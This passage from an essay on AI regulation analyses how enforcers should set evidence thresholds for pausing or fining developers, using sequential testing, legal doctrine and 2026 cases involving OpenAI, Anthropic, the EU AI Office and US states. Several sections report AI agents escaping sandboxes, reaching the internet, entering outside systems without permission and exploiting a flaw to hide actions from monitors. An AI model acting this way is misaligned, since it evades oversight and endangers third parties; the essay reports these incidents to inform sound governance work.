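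The monthly chance of harm, h, is probably the hardest number to estimate for AI. Nobody has observed enough serious breaches to say whether it is 2% or 0.02%, and the harm required to justify a pause differs a hundredfold between those figures. The losses from a pause are easier to estimate, and an enforcer can reduce them by restricting less. Designing a less disruptive restriction may therefore help the enforcer more than arguing over h.

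### Adding up weak signals

Evidence of a breach often builds up from many observations, none of them alarming on its own. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for judging evidence as it arrives, so that the US military could inspect munitions with fewer tests. He published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

Suppose an auditor checks a developer's logs every month. If the developer is hiding a serious breach, the auditor finds a small unexplained gap in two months out of three. If the developer is complying, the auditor finds one in one month out of three, for innocent reasons. Since a gap is twice as likely under a breach and a clean audit is twice as likely under compliance, the auditor can keep a score, adding 1 point for each gap and subtracting 1 for each clean audit.

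Wald's test sets two limits in advance. With α the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a miss, the auditor finds a breach when the evidence so far is at least

**(1 − β) / α**

times as likely under a breach as under compliance. The auditor clears the developer when that ratio falls to β / (1 − α), and otherwise carries on. If both error rates are 1 in 17, or about 6%, the limits are 16 and 1/16, which correspond to scores of +4 and −4. The auditor needs about 11 audits on average to reach one of them. A test that fixed the number of audits beforehand would need 21 to be as accurate.

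Wald's test assumes that the developer has either been in breach all along or never. A developer may instead comply for two years and then stop. If the auditor had kept a running total throughout, it would stand at about −8 by then, and new gaps would first have to cancel those old points. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) the British statistician E. S. Page solved this by never letting the total fall below zero:

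**new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 1 for a gap, or − 1 for a clean audit)**

In the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, the auditor raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level. Setting a higher level reduces false alarms but slows detection.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a new breach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 9 months |
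| 5 | 14 years | 12 months |
| 6 | 30 years | 15 months |

Each extra point roughly doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection by only about three months. More frequent audits help even more. If weekly audits were as informative as monthly ones, level 6 would detect a breach in about 15 weeks and raise a false alarm about once every seven years.

A gap in the logs may be a minor breach that an enforcer would sensibly leave unpunished, but several gaps together can be evidence of a serious one. If 5% of developers are hiding a serious breach, one gap raises the probability to 9.5%, two in a row to 17%, three to 30% and four to 46%. An enforcer that closed each case separately would never put the probability above 9.5%, but one that kept the records could justify a pause after the second gap if the harm at stake were 400 units.

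The auditor also has to subtract points for clean audits. Otherwise, at one point per gap, a fully compliant developer would reach four points in about a year. The calculation assumes that each month's result is independent of the others. But one faulty logging tool could cause gaps month after month until someone fixes it, and those gaps would amount to a single piece of evidence.

### A low threshold for pausing and a high one for punishing

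In this example, an enforcer that wanted to be 90% sure before imposing a fine would need a score of eight. If the developer is in breach, the score takes six months on average to reach two and 24 months to reach eight. At 2% a month, the breach has about a 30% chance of causing irreversible harm during the 18 months in between. An enforcer that used one evidence threshold for both decisions would have to either run that risk or fine developers that are probably innocent.

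An enforcer can delay a fine, because a larger fine later can deter just as well. If companies discount money by 10% a year, a $110 million fine next year deters about as well as a $100 million fine today. No such adjustment makes up for a late pause. The earlier rule of proof, that an enforcer should act when q > A / (A + M), also supports pausing on weaker evidence than fining, because a short pause harms an innocent developer far less than a heavy fine and a reputation for cheating. An enforcer can also order a pause before any accident has happened, whereas near-miss damages require one.

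American judges use similar reasoning for preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that restrain someone until a case is decided. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant one if

**P × harm to the plaintiff from refusing > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant from granting**

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harms are those that the final judgment could not repair. Other courts have been stricter. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which concerned the effect of navy sonar on whales, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A 0.6% monthly chance of a catastrophe would probably fail that test however bad the catastrophe was. A legislature that wants regulators to act on small chances of enormous harm would therefore do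 better to say so in the statute than to rely on ordinary injunctions.

The enforcer can also choose something milder than a pause, such as extra monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Suppose extra monitoring costs 0.2 units a month and prevents half of the danger, while a full pause costs 1 unit and prevents all of it. With the original probabilities, monitoring is the best choice when the harm is between 67 and 267 units, and a full pause is best above that. A pause is still better than doing nothing once the harm exceeds 167 units.

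A low threshold is defensible only if the measure stays provisional. An indefinite pause can do a company more damage than a fine, even though no one has proved a breach. Its monthly cost may also grow as customers leave. Suppose each month's pause would prevent a harm of 10 units, and its cost rises from 1 unit in the first month to 2 in the second and 3 in the third. The probability of harm needed to justify the pause then rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. The enforcer should therefore have to produce stronger evidence each time it renews a pause, and the pause should lapse if it can't.

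Compensation could further protect innocent developers. US federal courts usually require a private party that obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A regulator could similarly compensate developers for mistaken pauses, except where a developer's own poor records caused the suspicion, since paying in those cases would reward poor record-keeping.

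### When a pause does lasting damage

Pausing can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, delaying it by a month would lead to 1,000 deaths. With the probabilities used above, the pause would be justified only if it guarded against a catastrophe that could kill more than 167,000 people. Some AI risks are that large, but many are not, so irreversibility alone is not enough to decide whether to pause.

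A lost lead is harder to deal with. Suppose that pausing one developer lets a less careful rival get ahead, and that this raises the monthly chance of a similar catastrophe by r. The condition becomes

**(q × h − r) × H > c**

If r is 0.3%, half of the 0.6% monthly risk that the pause removes, the harm H has to exceed 333 units to justify the pause. If r is 0.6% or more, the pause does no good however large the harm, because H multiplies both r and the risk that the pause removes. This makes a pause that covers all the leading developers much easier to justify than one that covers a single company.

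In one real case, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but disabled both models. The government then let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 and lifted all the controls on June 30, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

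The shutdown was commercially costly, but a delay of less than three weeks probably did not change who leads in AI, despite critics' argument that it gave Chinese developers valuable time to catch up. The order came quickly and the government relaxed it in stages, both features of a good provisional measure. But neither the government nor Anthropic explained what technical changes had led to its removal, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned that the models were safe, Anthropic fixed the flaw, or the government gave in.

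### Whether repeated false alarms erode authority

If the threshold is low, many pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. An enforcer that acts at a probability of 10% will be wrong in nine out of ten cases at that level. Developers and the public may come to ignore an enforcer that is wrong so often.

Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how serious this is. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where the recent false alarm rate was higher. But Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that unnecessary hurricane evacuation orders had little effect on whether people in the Carolinas left the next time. People may forgive a mistaken warning more readily when they can see why officials gave it. Everyone can see a storm turn away at the last moment,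 but the evidence behind an AI pause may be secret.

An enforcer can include this damage to its authority in its decision. If each unnecessary pause does 2 units of damage, the original example becomes 0.006 × H > 1 + 0.7 × 2, and the harm has to exceed 400 units instead of 167. The damage should be smaller if the enforcer says from the start that a pause is not an accusation and later publishes what it found. The enforcer may also find a real weakness instead of the breach it expected, and few people would call that pause a mistake.

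### Enormous losses and the precautionary principle

If H is large enough, the condition seems to justify stopping almost anything. If each of about eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess regulations, the loss from human extinction is $80 quadrillion. With a 2% monthly chance of harm, a pause that costs $1 billion a month would be worthwhile even if the chance of a serious breach were less than one in a million. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar problem for climate policy in 2009. He showed that under some assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, so society should give up almost everything to make it slightly less likely. William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about extreme outcomes.

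A tiny chance of a huge loss is not enough to justify a pause, because a pause can also add risk. Suppose the chance of a breach is one in a million, and a pause would lower the monthly chance of extinction by two in 100 million. If the pause also raises the risk from a rival by three in 100 million, it makes extinction more likely. Nobody can measure either figure, so nobody knows whether pausing or carrying on is safer. An enforcer should therefore require specific evidence of a breach and a plausible account of how it could lead to the harm. This argument does not justify ignoring well-supported risks of 1% or 5%, which are ordinary probabilities with very large stakes.

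The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against taking any risk forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that delays a drug to check its safety may let patients who need it die. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear new or vivid dangers and to pay more attention to possible losses than to gains they never receive.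 An enforcer would make this mistake if it vividly imagined an escaped model but overlooked the patients who went without the model's help.

Sunstein still defended a narrower principle of precaution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), drawing on Arrow and Fisher. When a harm is irreversible and regulators expect to learn more, they should be willing to pay something to keep their options open, as an investor pays for a financial option. He also supported a margin of safety against catastrophes, provided that regulators consider the costs and look for irreversible losses from both acting and not acting. This version is close to the condition for a pause given above. Under it, regulators should not wait for certainty, but they must still work out how much a precaution is worth.

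### OpenAI's pauses in training

The clearest examples of provisional measures in AI are ones a company imposed on itself. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters if the runs could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

In August, OpenAI took stronger action on less evidence. It slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.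 This approach is sensible because some information comes only from training.

Not everyone believed the explanation. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that internet users had asked what evidence outsiders could see, and whether OpenAI had set a pattern other laboratories might use to excuse disappointing training runs. It is hard for outsiders to tell a real safety pause from such an excuse. But the August pause came while investors were complaining about the company's slow revenue growth, which made pausing more costly and the explanation therefore a little more believable.

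In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and an agent reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Israel National News reported that OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements, and that a spokesperson did not expect the pause to be the last.

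During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI used what it learned from the pause to fix the flaws it found, and resumed training on October 1.

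Outsiders did not learn until October 23 that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The weaknesses they found included one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

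According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was running frontier training without live internet access, and a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage. These reviews are internal, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's decisions to pause look reasonable by the standards set out here. Its decisions to resume are harder to judge, because OpenAI both bore the cost of pausing and decided when the evidence was good enough to resume.

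### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wanted someone else to make that decision. On September 28, during the second pause, he asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that would bar the company from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The other orders he sought include a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and limits on how OpenAI describes the product's safety (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

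The motion is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. It relies heavily on statements by people at OpenAI. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that humans could control them. Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The state argued that the company had in effect asked the government "to tie them to the mast."

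OpenAI replied that it had already paused training and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also wanted rules for the whole industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. This reply addresses part of the state's concern, but Florida wanted an outsider to approve new models while the case lasted. OpenAI resumed training three days later on its own judgement.

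The legal test that Florida proposed is poorly suited to deciding whether to ban training. The state argued that its consumer protection law required it to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, which it could do by showing that it was likely to win the case. But the lawsuit is largely about how OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT. Even a 90% chance of proving that OpenAI misled parents would be little evidence about whether the next training run is dangerous. To judge the ban, a court would need separate estimates of that danger and of the harm the ban would cause.

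The request also resembles a licensing scheme more than a pause, because OpenAI could keep developing models that an independent party approved. How much this would restrict the company depends on who that party is and how quickly it can decide. A week-long review would set the company back little, but a year-long one could erase its lead and leave the reviewers with no better information than they had after a month.

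Tom's Hardware noted that the provision Florida cited allows injunctions that are effective throughout the state, and doubted that one would bind OpenAI elsewhere. If the company could train the same model in another state, the order would burden it without removing much of the danger. The federal government or the European Commission, which can restrict a model under the EU AI Act, would be better placed to impose such a pause. But the federal government was moving away from this kind of intervention. The day after Florida filed, President Trump announced a "morally binding" accord under which leading companies would commission independent assessments and have a committee of their own directors review them.

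The court had not ruled on the motion when these reports appeared. In November, California filed its own suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct the state considers dangerous, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open about them. If that is true, it supports an early order to preserve logs and admit inspectors. Such an order would cost far less than a halt to training and would produce the evidence needed to decide whether a halt is justified.

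## How much discretion enforcers have and how they have used it

The attorneys general of Florida and California chose to sue OpenAI, though no law obliged them to. They also decided which company to sue and what to ask for. Lawyers call this freedom enforcement discretion, and most enforcers have a great deal of it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act on a breach.

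### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

A legislature could remove most of this discretion by fixing the response in advance, such as a $20 million fine for any developer that releases a model before finishing its promised tests. Whether that is wise depends partly on how often the situation arises. Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules take more work to write than general standards but less work to apply. If a precise rule costs an extra $3 million to draft and saves $100,000 of argument in each case, it breaks even after 30 cases. A regulator that oversees only a handful of AI developers may not see 30 cases before the technology changes. Rules therefore suit duties that arise with every model, such as filing deadlines, better than they suit unusual events like the Hugging Face break-in.

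Companies can also plan around a fixed rule, such as SB 53's compute threshold. An enforcer with discretion can act against a company that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

Enforcers may use their discretion badly. Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often bend regulation to their own benefit, which economists call capture. AI regulators are vulnerable to capture because they need developers' cooperation to see the models. Governments also have money at stake. AI companies brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California still sued OpenAI, so a financial stake does not always prevent enforcement.

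Discretion also permits selective enforcement. An official can target a political opponent or whichever company is easiest to prosecute, which in AI may well be the company that disclosed the most.

A third problem is that enforcers with discretion may make threats they won't carry out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government free to do what seems best at each moment can end up worse off than one bound by a rule. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it says it will not build flood defences there. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. Similarly, a regulator might threaten to ban any model released without safety tests. If hospitals already rely on the model when the regulator finds out, the developer can expect a milder response.

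Suppose a ban would cost the developer $5 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance the regulator would impose it. The threat has an expected cost of $50 million. A $300 million fine that the regulator would impose half the time has an expected cost of $150 million, so the smaller penalty deters three times as much.

### A ladder of responses

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a way to keep discretion but give it an order. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992) they described a ladder of responses, which they drew as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom:

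1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil penalty
4. A criminal penalty
5. Suspension of the company's licence
6. Loss of the licence

The regulator normally starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if a company refuses to cooperate, and returns to milder ones once it cooperates. At first the regulator rarely knows whether a breach was accidental or deliberate, and the company's reaction to each step helps to show which it was. Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion worked best when everyone knew that the regulator could impose much harsher penalties. Intermediate penalties matter too, because a regulator that can only send letters or close a company down will mostly send letters.

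In an invented example, a regulator finds ten breaches. Eight are honest mistakes that the developers would correct after a letter, and two are deliberate. A letter costs the regulator $20,000 and a full case costs $2 million. Prosecuting all ten would cost $20 million. Under the ladder, the regulator sends ten letters and prosecutes the two developers that ignore them, which costs $4.2 million, but the two deliberate breaches continue for perhaps six months longer. The ladder is cheaper overall only if each deliberate breach does less than about $1.3 million of harm a month.

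For that reason the ladder is a poor guide when a breach could cause a catastrophe. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made this objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that a regulator facing such a risk may have to go straight to the upper steps. A quick provisional measure fits that advice because it lets the regulator stop the dangerous activity first and work out the motive later.

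A developer may also breach a commitment once because it expects only a warning. The regulator can limit this by keeping a record, so that its response to a second breach starts with a stronger sanction, and by skipping the warning when a breach was clearly deliberate. Capture is harder to prevent, because a regulator that spends years in friendly talks with a company may never escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the negotiations, so that someone would notice if the regulator had been captured.

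The evidence for the ladder is mixed. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) studied inspections of Australian nursing homes and found that inspectors who made their disapproval clear but treated staff with respect got better compliance than inspectors who were tolerant or who humiliated people. This supports firm persuasion, but the study provides little evidence about moving up and down the steps, and Braithwaite was testing his own theory.

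Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the ladder more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using Australian companies' dealings with the national competition and consumer regulator. They found few cases in which the regulator had escalated and relented as the theory prescribes, but companies' behaviour seemed to improve in those cases. Respectful treatment improved companies' attitudes without clearly changing their behaviour.

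The study most relevant to AI pledges is *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), in which Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked at American factories that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to police themselves. Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Factories with poor records were less likely to follow through. A voluntary pledge can therefore be worth something, but mainly where inspectors are already present, which is mostly not the case for AI.

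### The European Union's first months of enforcement

The EU at first relied on persuasion alone. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision during that year was very cooperative.

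Cooperation had some success. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the voluntary Code of Practice, although Meta refused and X signed only the chapter on safety and security (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But by the end of the year, more than 30 companies had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about it, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. That is a large number for a legal requirement, though some may be small firms that barely knew about the duty.

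The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler; Wright, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). The August 29 date given on Mondaq is too late, because on August 26 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

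The requests covered copyright and safety. On safety, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider got a request, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. That may be a sensible use of staff, but it also means that some companies avoided a formal request because they had a good relationship with the regulator, and outsiders cannot tell whether those companies had given better answers.

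The Commission's powers resemble the ladder fairly closely, although it does not have to climb them in order.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Hold informal talks and rely on the voluntary code | Since 2025 |
| Request for information | Demand documents, with fines for misleading answers | Since August 24 |
| Formal proceedings | Investigate a suspected failure | Reportedly planned |
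| Evaluation | Test a model itself | No formal evaluation announced |
| Corrective measures | Order a developer to reduce a risk | None announced |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None |
| Restriction | Limit, withdraw or recall a model | None |

How well the Commission can test models depends on its access to them. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls, and an official admitted this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

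In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

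### Whether the AI Act reaches a test that went wrong

A formal case would first have to settle whether the Act covers both companies' incidents, which happened during tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that it would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

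Both sides can cite the text. Article 2 contains the exemption, but Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model already on sale in Europe when its developer ran the test.

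Under the official's interpretation, if two developers tested equally dangerous models in equally weak sandboxes and only one model escaped, the Commission could fine only that model's developer, although both had taken the same risk. Deterrence would then depend on luck, and the Commission would have to wait for an escape before it could act. Relying on the duty to assess risks from development would avoid this, because a developer breaches that duty by assessing the risk badly, whether or not anything escapes.

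### Dialogue or early penalties

Just before the new powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and campaign groups had written to the Commission's leaders asking for a firmer approach. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and to act before a major incident forced it to.

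The two positions are closer than they sound, because the ladder begins with dialogue but works only if companies believe that the regulator will escalate. By December the Commission had moved from informal talks to formal demands and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, was close to opening an investigation. After four months, it is too early to fault the Commission for not having fined anyone. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. At that speed, a case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028, several generations of models after the incidents.

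Safeguards are needed right away, but a fine can come later if it is large enough to make up for the delay. The Commission could therefore meet much of Touzet's demand without an early fine by ordering corrective measures during an investigation. It could also fine a company for giving a misleading answer, which should be much quicker to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

Staff numbers limit what the AI Office can do. According to Soares, it had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. Political pressure may limit it further. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A regulator that fears retaliation has a reason to prefer dialogue regardless of the evidence,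 and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being patient or trying to avoid retaliation.

The AI Office has opened some channels that make it harder for the office to quietly do nothing. Mätzler lists complaint and whistleblower tools, along with a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. Those companies also have a legal right to complain about the model's provider. When they complain, they do part of the job that Ayres and Braithwaite gave to public interest groups, although a complainant cannot force the office to act or see what it does with the complaint.

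### California's suit against OpenAI

California moved faster and skipped most of the escalation steps. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September 2026, then sued on November 16. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) had already announced a subpoena over the same break-in in August.

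The suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. A court can order the defendant to remove the danger, so the state can act on a risk before anyone has died. In 2017 a California appeals court used the doctrine to uphold an order requiring three companies to pay to clean up old lead paint in homes. The doctrine's weakness is that it is vague. No rule had specified how secure OpenAI's test environment had to be, so a court would decide that afterwards.

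The claim under the Unfair Competition Law is partly about OpenAI's safety promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the promises deceptive, the Associated Press reported. For this part of the case, the state has to show what OpenAI said and that its practice was materially different, but doesn't have to establish a general standard for how safe a laboratory should be.

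SB 53 appears to play little or no part in the complaint. Accounts in the Associated Press, CBS News and the Los Angeles Times mention no claim under it. That would fit the law's limits, since state officials had already decided that the incident was not reportable, and a claim that OpenAI broke its own safety framework would have reopened the dispute over what the framework meant. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, which lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute. But the Los Angeles Times describes the claim as one about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices.

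Another possible basis for Bonta was the binding agreement he signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an agreement can be more useful than a statute because the company has accepted specific duties, but its value depends on how precisely the two sides wrote it.

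### Eighty incidents or nineteen

Attorney General Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16. The gap could reflect underreporting, but the two figures may count different things. Bonta's office describes the 80 variously as incidents, cyber incidents and losses of control, and one published case could contain several escapes. OpenAI might also have left out events it considered trivial.

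OpenAI could settle the matter by explaining how the two lists relate, but the state complains that it has not. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with mostly public material, including "self-serving blog posts", plus a few dozen redacted messages that described some incidents only in general terms. No court has tested that description. The AI Office similarly considered OpenAI's voluntary documents insufficient, although its criticism was milder and also applied to Anthropic.

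The most important part of Bonta's suit is probably its request for an order that OpenAI change its practices. The civil penalties matter least, since they would total at most $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Taking away profits matters more, but it has the same weakness as Iklé's restorative measures, because a company that sometimes escapes detection still comes out ahead on average. It is also unclear what profit OpenAI made from testing a research model that it never meant to sell.

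OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical report and independent review it had published, and said it had notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed one, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

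This is a weak legal defence. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a company asked the US Supreme Court to delay an order against it until its competitors faced the same restriction, and the court left that choice to the agency. California courts do not have to give Bonta the same discretion, but few courts excuse a breach because the enforcer has not yet pursued everyone else. There are also reasons to begin with OpenAI. Hundreds of its agents took part in the attack, its staff had seen warning signs weeks before, and, if the state is right, the company withheld answers.

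The complaint deserves more weight as a point about policy. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures. If developers conclude that the company that publishes most gets sued first, they will publish less. Bonta could reduce this risk by asking the other developers the same questions and explaining why he did or did not sue them.

### The White House Accord

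The federal government chose persuasion alone. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two-page text asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
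- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Three of the four layers belong to the company, which also hires the auditor. Nobody outside has a right to see the results. The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump said AI firms should police themselves.

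On December 3 the administration and the companies added dates (CNA, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. The dates are an improvement because anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. But they cover only whether these arrangements exist, so a company could meet every date with an undemanding auditor and a committee that asks no questions.

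Short and Toffel found that American factories were more likely to follow through on commitments made without an explicit threat of sanctions, and that they did best under heavy inspection. The companies signed the accord without such a threat, but it provides for no inspection.

### Whether deception law could enforce a pledge

A pledge can have legal consequences even if it sets no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

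The FTC has used this law against companies that broke voluntary promises. Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme, once let companies move personal data from Europe to the United States if they declared that they followed certain privacy principles. The FTC treated a false declaration as deception, and in 2011 it included such a charge in a case against Google. An AI company that falsely told its customers it complied with the White House Accord would be in a similar position.

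How far this goes depends on the wording of the company's statement. A company that announces on December 31 that it has hired an outside auditor, when it has not, has made a false statement of fact. If it said only that it would aim to convene a committee by January 31 and the committee meets in March, it has hardly misled anyone. A promise about the future is deceptive mainly when the company never meant to keep it or keeps advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic's February revision of its scaling policy would be hard to attack as deceptive because the company made the change openly.

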